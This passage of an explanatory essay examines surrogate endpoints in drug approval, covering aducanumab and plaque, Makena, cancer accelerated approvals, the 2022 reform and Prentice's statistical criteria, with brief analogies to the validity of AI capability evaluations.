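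FDA statisticians disagreed with the neuroscience office early on. At an internal meeting in September 2019, the agency's statistical reviewer concluded that the data did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. After the statisticians raised concerns, their colleagues stopped inviting them to the joint working group with Biogen.

Biogen completed its application in July 2020, and the FDA's outside advisers met on 6 November to consider whether the drug helped patients. The FDA asked them whether Biogen had strong evidence that aducanumab affected the biology of the disease. Five members voted yes, none voted no and six were uncertain, according to Alzforum. The FDA then asked whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency did not ask the advisers about accelerated approval.

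For the next five months the FDA continued to consider traditional approval. On 7 April 2021 an internal council of senior staff viewed that option unfavourably. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead, with plaque as the surrogate, and on 7 June it approved the drug.

### The FDA's reasons

On the day of the approval, Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the committee's chairman in a letter, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. He wrote that the advisers' discussion of the conflicting trials had led the FDA to look again at accelerated approval, which it had discussed earlier in the drug's development. The FDA had found substantial evidence that aducanumab reduced plaque, and it judged this reduction "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

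By this reasoning, the FDA did not overrule its advisers, because they had rejected the claim that the trials proved a clinical benefit and the agency no longer relied on that claim. Dunn also stressed that patients badly needed a treatment, as the FDA had approved no new Alzheimer's drug since 2003. Some researchers supported the decision. Ron Petersen of the Mayo Clinic told Alzforum that approving the drug first and requiring proof of benefit soon after was the best path. Jeffrey Cummings of the University of Nevada called the decision courageous and thought that aducanumab's results fitted those emerging for three similar antibodies, lecanemab, donanemab and gantenerumab.

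Critics objected to the surrogate and to how the FDA had arrived at it. Lon Schneider of the University of Southern California called the approval "face-saving" by an agency that had championed the drug. Another researcher, commenting at Alzforum, knew of only one trial, of donanemab, that had definitely linked lower amyloid to better cognition, and said many others had found a weak link or none. Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs* that when the FDA approved aducanumab, nobody had shown that drugs with larger effects on amyloid had larger effects on patients.

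Todd Golde of the University of Florida had a more basic worry about the scans, which measure the signal from a tracer that sticks to amyloid. He thought a weaker signal probably meant less amyloid, but as far as he knew, nobody had confirmed this by examining the brain of a patient who died after treatment. AI researchers would call this a question of construct validity.

The most serious difficulty is that the FDA already had clinical results for aducanumab. Its advisers had relied on CD4 counts for didanosine because the clinical trials were still running, but the agency turned to plaque for aducanumab because the 78-week results of two large trials conflicted. The plaque data could not resolve the conflict, since the drug had removed plaque in both trials.

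The approval also left the question open for years, because the FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial. Congress had not yet given the agency the power to require that such a trial be under way before approval.

Within weeks of the approval, three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

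### What the congressional investigation found

The House staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. The agency did not keep a full record, so the true number is unknown. The FDA's internal review found the frequent contact appropriate given the need for a treatment, but said the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects".

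The internal review was more critical of the briefing document for the November 2020 meeting. The FDA and a company usually give advisers separate documents, so the advisers can compare the company's case with the agency's assessment. For aducanumab, the FDA and Biogen wrote one document together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's section. The agency's statisticians had two or three days to comment on the draft. The review concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when the FDA's reviewers disagreed.

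The first label also covered Alzheimer's disease in general, although the trials had enrolled only people with early disease. According to the House committees, the FDA recommended the broad wording and Biogen accepted it despite reservations among some of its staff. The agency narrowed the label to early disease a month after approval.

Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year for a patient of average weight. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses the value of drugs, had estimated that $2,500 to $8,000 would be cost-effective. Biogen had projected that annual sales might peak at $18 billion. But several large hospitals and insurers declined to offer or pay for the drug, and its sales in 2021 were $3 million. Biogen cut the price by about half from January 2022.

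In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most older Americans, decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in approved studies. Biogen had expected Medicare members to make up more than 85 percent of its target patients. That month Biogen withdrew its application to sell the drug in the European Union, and in May it told investors that it was eliminating most of the drug's commercial operation. The FDA had accepted the surrogate, but Medicare wanted evidence that patients did better, and its refusal to pay without it largely ended the drug's prospects.

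### Lecanemab, donanemab and gantenerumab

Trials of three similar antibodies soon provided a better test of the surrogate. Biogen and its partner Eisai tested lecanemab in Clarity AD, a trial with 1,795 participants. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on the CDR-SB and those on placebo by 1.66. The difference of 0.45 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67) is 27 percent of the decline on placebo. This benefit is only slightly larger than the one in EMERGE, but the estimate is more precise, and there was no identically designed trial with a conflicting result.

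Lecanemab also removed a lot of plaque. Researchers often measure plaque in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 is typical of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to *Clinical amyloid and tau positron emission tomography imaging in Alzheimer's disease*, lecanemab lowered patients' plaque by an average of about 55 centiloids over 18 months. Donanemab, made by Eli Lilly, lowered it by more than 80 centiloids in a mid-sized trial. In its main trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, donanemab also significantly slowed decline on the CDR-SB, and the FDA approved it in July 2024.

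In November 2022, by contrast, Roche reported that its drug gantenerumab had failed to slow cognitive decline in two trials. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes the drug's effect on plaque as robust. In 2021, Cummings had named gantenerumab as one of the drugs whose early results supported aducanumab.

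The European Medicines Agency at first refused to authorise either lecanemab or donanemab, according to Ren and colleagues, because it was concerned about their limited effect on cognition and their side effects, including ARIA. It authorised both after a second examination. The 2026 meta-analysis likewise found that this class of drugs modestly slowed decline and substantially increased ARIA. The slowing came mainly from lecanemab and donanemab.

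Brandy Matthews, a vice president at Eli Lilly, told Psychiatric Times in *Developments in Donanemab With Brandy Matthews, MD* that newer data on donanemab show amyloid plaque returning at only about 2.4 centiloids a year after treatment ends. This shows that the drug has a lasting effect on the surrogate, but not whether it has a lasting effect on patients.

Corriere Nazionale's *Alzheimer, ottimi risultati con donanemab* (2026) describes another analysis, which compared 157 patients who needed more than 76 weeks of donanemab with 393 who had finished treatment by then. The first group started with more plaque, an average of 122 centiloids against 95, but had similar CDR-SB scores, so the amount of plaque in a patient's brain is a poor guide to how impaired that patient is. The first group was also younger, and younger brains may cope with more damage. The two groups later had similar cognitive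 results, but because patients were not assigned to them at random, this does not show what effect clearing the plaque had.

### Does removing more plaque help patients more?

Comparing individual patients in EMERGE and ENGAGE cannot show whether plaque is a good surrogate. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, which argues in favour of the surrogate, explains that researchers cannot observe a drug's benefit in one person, because the benefit is the difference between how that person does on the drug and how they would have done without it. Researchers have to compare groups instead. The better test is trial-level surrogacy, as it was for viral load. Researchers check whether the antibodies that remove more plaque also slow decline more.

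Ren and colleagues did this with 23 trials of seven antibodies. Some trials tested several doses, so there were 39 comparisons between an antibody and placebo. They fitted a line that predicts the effect on the CDR-SB from the effect on plaque. For a good surrogate, this line should pass close to zero, so that a drug with no effect on plaque has no effect on patients. The line should also have a clear slope, and the trials should lie close to it.

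Their line met these conditions fairly well. It passed almost exactly through zero. Its slope was 1.41, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.60 to 2.21. For a drug that lowers the plaque signal by 0.25 units, about midway between the results in EMERGE and ENGAGE, the line predicts a benefit of roughly 0.4 points on the CDR-SB.

However, the prediction is imprecise. The trials varied around the line with an estimated variance of 0.02, so a particular drug's true benefit could easily be 0.28 points higher or lower than predicted. A drug with a predicted benefit of 0.4 points might have a true benefit anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, even before allowing for uncertainty about the slope.

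The relationship was also much less certain for any single drug. When the researchers analyzed aducanumab or lecanemab alone, the data were compatible with no relationship. When they also used data from the other drugs to inform each drug's estimate, they found a moderate relationship for those two and still no clear one for the other five, including donanemab. A shortage of trials is probably not the whole reason. Few trials of donanemab were available, but bapineuzumab, an older antibody with about as much data as aducanumab and lecanemab, also showed no clear relationship.

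The choice of clinical measure mattered too. Plaque reduction only weakly predicted results on a second scale and did not predict them on a third, the Mini-Mental State Examination, which is poor at detecting small changes and was reported in fewer trials. Even so, the evidence supports plaque as a surrogate for one score among patients on one class of drug. Ren and colleagues warn that the relationship may not hold for new treatments.

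### Too small to matter?

In April 2026 Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, published a much more negative assessment, based on 17 trials of anti-amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants in total. According to Newsmax's *Alzheimer's Drugs Provide No Meaningful Benefit* (2026), the reviewers described the effects on cognitive decline and dementia as "absent or trivial". They also found that the drugs probably increase the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. Edo Richard, the senior researcher, said there was no correlation between removing amyloid and clinical benefit.

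Eisai replied that the reviewers had grouped failed drugs with effective ones. The Alzheimer's Association, a patient organisation, asked Cochrane to withdraw the review, according to Fox News' *Alzheimer’s drugs slammed as ‘ineffective’ in major review, but critics push back*.

The objection is sound when judging how well lecanemab works, because averaging it with antibodies that removed little plaque will make it look weaker than it is. But the failed drugs are useful for judging the surrogate. An antibody that removed little plaque and did little for patients fits the idea that plaque matters, while gantenerumab counts against it. Ren and colleagues also included failed drugs, and they found a relationship because they compared the drugs with one another. Richard's claim that there is no correlation is hard to reconcile with their results, at least on the CDR-SB.

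The claim that the benefit is too small is stronger, because it does not depend on the failed drugs. Lecanemab's average benefit after 18 months was 0.45 points on the CDR-SB, less than the smallest step a clinician can record, which is half a point in one of the six areas. But some patients may gain much more than the average while others gain nothing.

Supporters prefer to describe the benefit as time gained. If patients on placebo declined at a steady rate, they reached 1.21 points after about 13 months, while the lecanemab group took 18 months, a delay of about five months. The Alzheimer's Association had campaigned for aducanumab under the slogan "More Time", arguing that even a modest delay would matter to families. Whether five months is worth regular infusions, repeated scans and a risk of brain swelling depends partly on what patients value, so trial results alone cannot settle it.

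Even if a reduction in plaque correctly predicts that a drug will help patients, the help may be too slight to justify the risks. Similarly, AI models that score higher on a virology test might reliably give more help to someone planning an attack, but the extra help might be too small to change what that person could do.

These findings partly support the FDA's 2021 judgment that plaque reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Across later trials, it has on average predicted benefit on the CDR-SB. But the FDA made that judgment before the trial-level evidence existed, and the evidence does not show that aducanumab works. ENGAGE found no benefit from the drug, and gantenerumab cleared plaque without helping patients.

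The remaining dispute is mostly about what happens after 18 months. If the drugs slow the underlying disease, the small early gap between treated and untreated patients should keep growing and could become large, but if they only delay decline once, the gap will stay at a few months. Eisai says that up to four years of data show that patients continue to benefit from lecanemab. But Clarity AD compared the drug with placebo for only 18 months. Without a placebo group after that, it is difficult to tell whether the benefit is growing or whether the patients who stay on treatment for years are the kind who decline more slowly anyway.

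## Makena and cancer drugs: what happens after accelerated approval

Biogen dropped aducanumab three years after the FDA approved it, according to Newsmax, long before its confirmatory trial was due. Other companies finish their confirmatory trials, but some of those trials fail, and the company may then fight to keep its drug on the market. In cancer, where the FDA uses accelerated approval most, whether a drug keeps its approval also depends on what the agency accepts as confirmation.

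### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, for pregnant women who had previously given birth preterm, meaning before 37 weeks. Babies born much earlier than that are more likely to die or have lasting disabilities. A drug that prolongs pregnancy should therefore help babies, but showing this directly takes a large trial.

The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in February 2011 based on one trial, which the obstetrician Paul Meis and his colleagues published in 2003. The trial measured delivery before 37 weeks, an intermediate endpoint used in place of measuring the babies' health. The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, was almost four times as large. Its two main endpoints were delivery before 35 weeks and a combined count of newborn deaths and serious illnesses.

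| | Meis trial (463 women) | PROLONG (1,708 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery before 37 weeks, hormone against placebo | 36.3% against 54.9% | 23.1% against 21.9% |
| Delivery before 35 weeks | 20.6% against 30.7% | 11.0% against 11.5% |
| Death or serious illness of the newborn | Too few cases to judge | 5.6% against 5.0% |

PROLONG could not test whether fewer preterm births lead to healthier babies, because the drug did not reduce preterm births. The weak point was most likely the first trial. More than half of its placebo group delivered early, while the investigators had expected about 37 percent, which is close to the rate they found in women given the hormone. The placebo group's high rate may have been due to chance.

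The company attributed the difference in results to the patients enrolled. About three-quarters of the women in PROLONG lived outside the United States, and their risk of preterm birth was much lower than in the Meis trial. Makena might still have worked for women at high risk, many of them Black. Black women made up more than half of the Meis trial but less than a tenth of PROLONG. The American women in PROLONG did not clearly benefit either, but there were only about 390 of them.

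It took more than four years from the failed result to remove the drug:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The company announces that PROLONG has failed |
| October 2019 | FDA advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing |
| August 2021 | The FDA agrees to hold the hearing |
| October 2022 | After a three-day hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market |
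| March 2023 | Covis, which now owns the drug, offers to stop selling it but wants time to wind down |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws the approval with immediate effect |

The trial had taken even longer. PROLONG began enrolling in November 2009, before the approval, and finished in October 2018. American women had little reason to risk a placebo once their doctors could prescribe the drug, so the investigators recruited mostly abroad. This weakened the trial as evidence about American patients and gave the company its main argument for keeping Makena on the market.

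### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

The FDA handled bevacizumab (Avastin), which starves tumours by blocking the growth of blood vessels, faster. In February 2008 the agency gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because adding it to chemotherapy had lengthened progression-free survival by about five and a half months, although patients did not live significantly longer.

In the two later trials on which the FDA mainly relied, bevacizumab delayed progression by only about one to three months, and patients again did not live longer. The FDA judged this benefit too small to justify side effects such as severe bleeding and holes in the bowel. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a report for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), says that four later trials showed no benefit in either progression-free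 or overall survival, which understates the drug's effect on progression.

The FDA proposed withdrawing bevacizumab's breast cancer approval in December 2010. The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed, and the commissioner withdrew the approval in November 2011 after a public hearing. Bevacizumab stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it off-label for breast cancer.

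Companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals of accelerated approvals, according to Kaltenboeck and her co-authors. Bevacizumab's took 11 months and Makena's took 30. The third, for the myeloma drug Pepaxto, took seven months under a faster procedure that Congress created in 2022.

### How often cancer drugs are confirmed

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff identified 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023. Each approval was for one use, or indication, so a drug could appear several times. For the 46 indications with more than five years of follow-up, they checked whether confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

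| Status after more than five years | Indications |
|---|---|
| Regular approval, with longer survival or better quality of life | 20 |
| Regular approval, with neither shown | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still under accelerated approval | 7 |

The FDA had converted 63 percent of the accelerated approvals to regular ones, but only 43 percent of the indications had shown a clinical benefit. *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* (McIntyre, 2024) reports that seven of the converted indications improved survival alone and six improved quality of life alone, which leaves seven that improved both.

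An older cohort looks worse by this standard. In a review described in *Journal for Clinical Studies*, confirmatory studies had shown longer survival for only 19 of 93 cancer approvals made between 1992 and May 2017. *Accelerated Approval in Oncology* (Mezher, 2018) reports that FDA officials who reviewed roughly the same 25 years concluded that most of the drugs had shown a clinical benefit. Much of the disagreement arises because the FDA may count a delay in tumour growth as a benefit.

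Defenders of the FDA object to treating a missing result as a failure. In BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, Steve Usdin argued that a drug may prolong life even if nobody has shown that it does. Some of Liu's examples support him. Two were drugs for chronic myeloid leukaemia that the FDA converted to regular approval based on genetic measures of remission. McIntyre notes that researchers have validated these measures as predictors of survival in that disease. Confirmatory trials can also understate any survival benefit, because patients taking a placebo or an older drug may switch to the new one when their cancer grows.

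These points explain some of the nine conversions without a demonstrated benefit, but patients still don't know whether those drugs help. The cancer specialist Ezekiel Emanuel told TRT World that five years should be enough to find out.

Researchers disagree about whether confirmation has become faster. Liu and colleagues found that the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite another analysis, in which it fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. If that analysis grouped drugs by the date of their accelerated approval, the later figure is probably too low, because it leaves out recent drugs that have not yet received regular approval. In both analyses, the time to withdrawal fell from nearly ten years to between three and four.

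### Confirming one surrogate with another

A cancer drug can receive accelerated approval and then regular approval without anyone showing that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The company first treats patients without a control group and measures the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. The FDA grants accelerated approval based on this result. The company then runs a randomised trial and shows that the drug lengthens progression-free survival. If the FDA accepts this as confirmation, it grants regular approval.

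A randomised trial that measures progression-free survival, the second surrogate, can show whether the drug works better than existing treatment. A longer time to progression also rules out the possibility that tumours shrank only briefly before growing back. But progression-free survival can miss deaths that the drug causes much later.

Liu and colleagues examined 48 accelerated approvals that the FDA converted to regular approval. The FDA based 21 of the conversions on progression-free survival, 19 on overall survival, and seven on response rate, with or without a measure of how long the responses lasted. It converted the remaining one despite a negative confirmatory trial. In 30 of the 48, the regular approval covered a different use from the accelerated one, such as treating patients earlier in their illness. A good result in those patients is only indirect evidence about the patients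 for whom the FDA first approved the drug.

The FDA may even grant regular approval based on more data on the same surrogate. Capmatinib, a lung cancer drug, received accelerated approval in 2020 for its response rate and the duration of those responses. Two years later, McIntyre reports, the FDA gave it regular approval on the same two measures from the same uncontrolled study, which had grown from 97 to 160 patients. Among previously untreated patients, the response rate was still 68 percent, and the median duration of response had risen from 12.6 to 16.6 months. Two-thirds of the patients in the study had severe side effects. The extra patients made the estimates more precise and the longer follow-up showed that responses lasted, but neither could show whether capmatinib prolonged life.

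None of the 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 were based on response rate, but seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 were. Edward Cliff, one of Liu's co-authors, said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it converts an approval, because getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug then becomes harder.

The agency doesn't always ask for survival data. RAPS describes a study in which only 21 percent of accelerated approvals both relied on trials without a comparison group and required the drugmaker to run a randomised trial with overall survival as a main endpoint.

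The 2026 JAMA analysis of 385 cancer approvals described earlier found that most never enter this process. According to RAPS, the share of approvals based on response rate rose from 10 percent to 42.6 percent over two decades, while the share based on overall survival fell from 40 percent to 18.7 percent. The researchers worried that the FDA was making too little use of accelerated approval, which requires another trial.

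An AI developer would do something similar if it confirmed a model's low score on one virology quiz with a low score on another. The second quiz could show whether the first score was a fluke, but it would be weak evidence of what people could do with the model in a laboratory.

### How well tumour measures predict survival

The evidence that tumour measures predict survival is mostly weak. According to FAS, only one of 15 FDA studies that tried to validate surrogates for cancer drugs found a strong correlation with overall survival.

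In multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, progression-free survival is moderately correlated with overall survival. McIntyre cites an analysis of trials from 2005 to 2019 that found a correlation of 0.65. Squaring that number gives the share of the variation in overall survival that is associated with variation in progression-free survival, about 43 percent, or less than half. In patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted treatment, the correlation was 0.76 and the share 58 percent.

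Progression-free survival can also be misleading about whether a drug extends life. In the BELLINI myeloma trial, the added drug reduced the rate of progression or death by 42 percent (a hazard ratio of 0.58), but the hazard ratio for death alone was 1.19, favouring placebo. Two other myeloma trials, which added pembrolizumab to existing drugs, had to stop early because of deaths. Their hazard ratios for death were 1.61 and 2.06, although progression-free survival showed no sign of harm.

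The FDA has nevertheless accepted an even earlier surrogate for myeloma, minimal residual disease, which is the small number of cancer cells that sensitive tests can still find after treatment. Two research groups pooled the trials that had measured it, one with 4,907 patients and the other with 12,926. Patients with no detectable cancer cells went longer without progression and lived longer. But across trials, treatments that left more patients with no detectable cells did not clearly improve survival more. The FDA's own analysis found only a weak link across trials between clearing the cells and progression-free survival, and none with overall survival.

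The agency's advisers still voted for the surrogate in 2024, and in January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance backing it for accelerated approval, according to *US FDA Finally Backs Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint For Accelerated Approval* (Mishra, 2026). There is a practical argument for this, since myeloma patients now live so long that a trial may take many years to show a difference in survival. A lack of correlation among a few trials may also mean only that there were too few deaths to detect one. But longer survival also gives late side effects more time to affect patients, and a shorter trial would collect less information about them before approval.

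### What patients gained from early access

Counting approvals gives a drug for a few hundred people the same weight as one for tens of thousands. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) counts patients instead, and estimates that between 2012 and 2020, 178,708 people on Medicare received cancer drugs for 90 indications that had accelerated approval at the time. About 45 percent took a drug for an indication with a proven survival benefit. Seventeen percent took a drug for an indication that the company or the FDA later withdrew.

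The researchers then estimated that getting the drugs before regular approval added 76,164 years to these patients' lives, an average of about five months each. Three indications accounted for 68 percent of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. The other 87 indications added about 24,000 years. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

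Researchers estimated these figures with a model, assuming that Medicare patients benefited as much as trial patients. When the researchers could not tell which of several approved uses a prescription was for, they assigned it to one with a survival benefit, if there was one. This tends to make early access look better.

The average gain is a serious argument for accelerated approval, because some patients would have died waiting for confirmation. But three approvals supplied most of the benefit, so a regulator cannot count on every new surrogate to produce a similar gain. More than half of the patients took drugs that had no proven effect on survival, and many had side effects from them.

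### The 2022 reform

Federal inspectors found that, by 2022, 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were past the trials' original completion dates. One of the longest delays was for pralatrexate (Folotyn), a lymphoma drug that the FDA approved in 2009. Its maker had not started the confirmatory trials when the drug was approved, and patients became harder to enrol as the drug became part of standard treatment. A new trial is due to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

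Congress responded in late 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which introduced the faster withdrawal procedure and gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The FDA has since explained that, for a trial to count as under way, the company must have begun enrolment, have a target completion date that reflects prompt work, and show that it is making enough progress to meet that date.

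Research on earlier approvals suggests that starting confirmatory trials early helps. Tibau Martorell and colleagues studied 102 cancer indications that the FDA had converted to regular approval by 2022. According to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), 79 percent of their confirmatory trials had begun before accelerated approval. Their paper, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, links faster confirmation to an early start, but also to larger benefits in the first trial and fewer serious safety concerns. Companies with a promising drug may simply begin sooner. An early start is also not always enough, since Makena's trial began 15 months before approval and still took almost nine years.

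Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer indications withdrawn between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The new law can explain only part of the increase, because the FDA had begun reviewing unconfirmed cancer approvals before Congress passed it. In most cases the company voluntarily withdrew the indication after the FDA asked it to.

Outside cancer, the FDA has applied the rules less consistently. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval to elamipretide (Forzinity) for Barth syndrome, a disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, based on leg muscle strength. The company was not due to start enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial until early 2026. It had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher that came with the approval, so the trial might never have happened if the FDA had required it to start first.

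Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is the harder case. Children with the disease gradually lose muscle function. The FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval in 2023 because it raised levels of a shortened muscle protein. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Treated children did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they stood up, and many parents considered these gains important.

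The FDA converted the accelerated approval to full approval for children who could walk and gave accelerated approval for those who could not. Several patients later died of acute liver failure. The agency demanded that the company, Sarepta, stop shipping the therapy, but after protests it again allowed treatment of patients who could walk. The 2022 law still let the FDA decide whether to act on a failed trial.

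### Disputes over policy in 2026

The FDA still regularly grants accelerated approval. Silverman (2026), in *Accelerated Approvals Perked Up While US FDA Excelled At Being Average*, reported that the number of these approvals rose in 2025. According to The Cancer Letter, the agency granted one in September 2026 to camizestrant, the breast cancer drug described earlier, which doctors must combine with another targeted drug. The agency based the approval on progression-free survival, which it has often accepted as confirmatory evidence for other cancer drugs.

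ICER's April 2026 report proposes that the FDA state publicly, before the confirmatory trial, how large a clinical benefit it expects from a given change in the surrogate. If the trial then fails, the agency would publicly explain what went wrong. It currently has no process for reconsidering a surrogate after a failure, and confidentiality rules limit what it can disclose. Companies may therefore keep using a surrogate that has already failed to predict benefit in another company's trial. ICER also wants outside advisers to review every accelerated approval, and it wants a rating of how uncertain each drug's benefit is.

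The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include Biogen and Eli Lilly, replied that "research shows the pathway is largely working as intended" and that its benefits outweigh the risks, according to Newsmax. The estimate by Naci and colleagues gives some support to this claim for cancer drugs as a group, but it doesn't address ICER's complaint that patients and doctors often can't tell which drugs have strong evidence behind them.

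The FDA has reduced the evidence it normally expects before any approval. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that it would by default expect one well-controlled trial instead of two. BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) reports that companies must also supply supporting evidence, such as data on how the drug works or results from related drugs. Makary and Prasad argued that modern biology offers other ways to tell whether a result is real. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer work, said that before he retired in December 2025 he had to approve a press release supporting the policy while still undecided about it.

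The second trial protects mainly against chance results. By the usual standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent ones. A second trial with the same surrogate does not show that the surrogate predicts how patients will fare, so the change matters most when the first result is a fluke, as Makena's may have been. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets expect the FDA to keep asking for further studies when a trial relies on a short-term surrogate, but the agency has not said how often it will.

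## How statisticians test a surrogate, and the same test for AI evaluations

To learn whether a surrogate predicts how patients fare, researchers need trials that measured both the surrogate and the clinical endpoint. Statisticians have been working out since 1989 what such trials must show to validate a surrogate. In October 2026, a researcher at Spotify applied their methods to changes in AI products.

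### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. He wanted a surrogate that could replace the clinical endpoint in tests of whether a treatment has any effect (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). Statisticians usually split his test into four conditions, listed in *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials*. In these conditions, Z is the treatment a patient receives, S is the surrogate, T is the clinical endpoint, and P(T | Z) is the probability of each outcome for patients on a given treatment.

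- The treatment affects the clinical endpoint: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
- The surrogate predicts the clinical endpoint: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
- Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth condition is what lets the surrogate replace the endpoint. If it holds, the death rate in a treatment group is

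P(death | Z) = Σ P(death | S = s) × P(S = s | Z),

where the sum runs over all the values *s* that the surrogate can take. The treatment appears only in the second factor, so it can change the death rate only by changing how many patients have each value of the surrogate. Researchers who know how the surrogate relates to death could then calculate a drug's effect on deaths without waiting for anyone to die.

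An invented example shows what happens when the fourth condition fails. Suppose a drug suppresses an abnormal heart rhythm. Without the drug, the rhythm is suppressed in 40 percent of patients, and those patients die less often than the rest. The drug raises this share to 90 percent, but it also adds 4 percentage points to every patient's risk of death through an effect unrelated to the rhythm.

| Invented example | Without the drug | On the drug |
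|---|---|---|
| Patients whose rhythm is suppressed | 40% | 90% |
| Deaths among them | 3% | 7% |
| Deaths among the other patients | 8% | 12% |
| Deaths among all patients | 6.0% | 7.5% |

Among treated patients, 7.5 percent die, which is worse than with no treatment. Someone who knew only the untreated death rates and the drug's effect on the rhythm would have predicted 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5 percent. The first three conditions hold. In both groups, patients with a suppressed rhythm die 5 points less often than the others, so the surrogate predicts individual patients' risk very well. Only comparing treated and untreated patients with the same rhythm reveals the harm, and that requires data on deaths. CAST provided such data for real antiarrhythmic drugs.

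In 1992 statisticians suggested a less strict measure, the share of a treatment's effect that disappears when researchers adjust for the surrogate. In this example, the drug's harm is 1.5 points before the adjustment and 4 points after it, so the share is negative.

### Why the criteria are hard to meet

A drug meets the fourth condition only if the surrogate captures its entire effect on the clinical endpoint. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A drug can fail it because of a single side effect that changes the risk of death without changing the surrogate.

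It is also hard to prove that a difference is zero. Researchers often settle for checking whether the treatment's effect stops being statistically significant once they adjust for the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, states the condition this way. But in a small trial even a large effect can fail to reach significance, so the less data researchers have, the more easily a surrogate passes. Before 2008, small safety trials of diabetes drugs looked reassuring for the same reason.

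The first condition requires a treatment already known to affect the clinical endpoint, so researchers must have already run the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Their findings may apply only to that treatment, because a marker can meet the criteria for one treatment but not for another.

A surrogate may pass the test by luck. In his talk for the Institute of Medicine, Fleming imagined a diabetes drug that reduces heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 percent, exactly as its effect on HbA1c predicts. The drug might have an extra benefit and an unrelated harm that happen to cancel out. The trial would show only the net effect, and the next drug might have the harm without the benefit.

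Another problem arises when something else, such as a patient's general health, influences both the surrogate and the endpoint. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that adjusting for the surrogate is not the same as controlling it in an experiment. Patients who reach the same surrogate value on different treatments may still differ in ways such as general health. For reasons like these, the reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

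### The surrogate paradox without a side effect

The drug in the first example caused harm through a path that bypassed the surrogate. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox and showed that it can arise even without such a path. This version is more troubling than a misleading correlation, because raising the surrogate does cause better outcomes on average.

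In another invented example, the surrogate is a blood marker that is either on or off, and the drug affects survival only by switching it.

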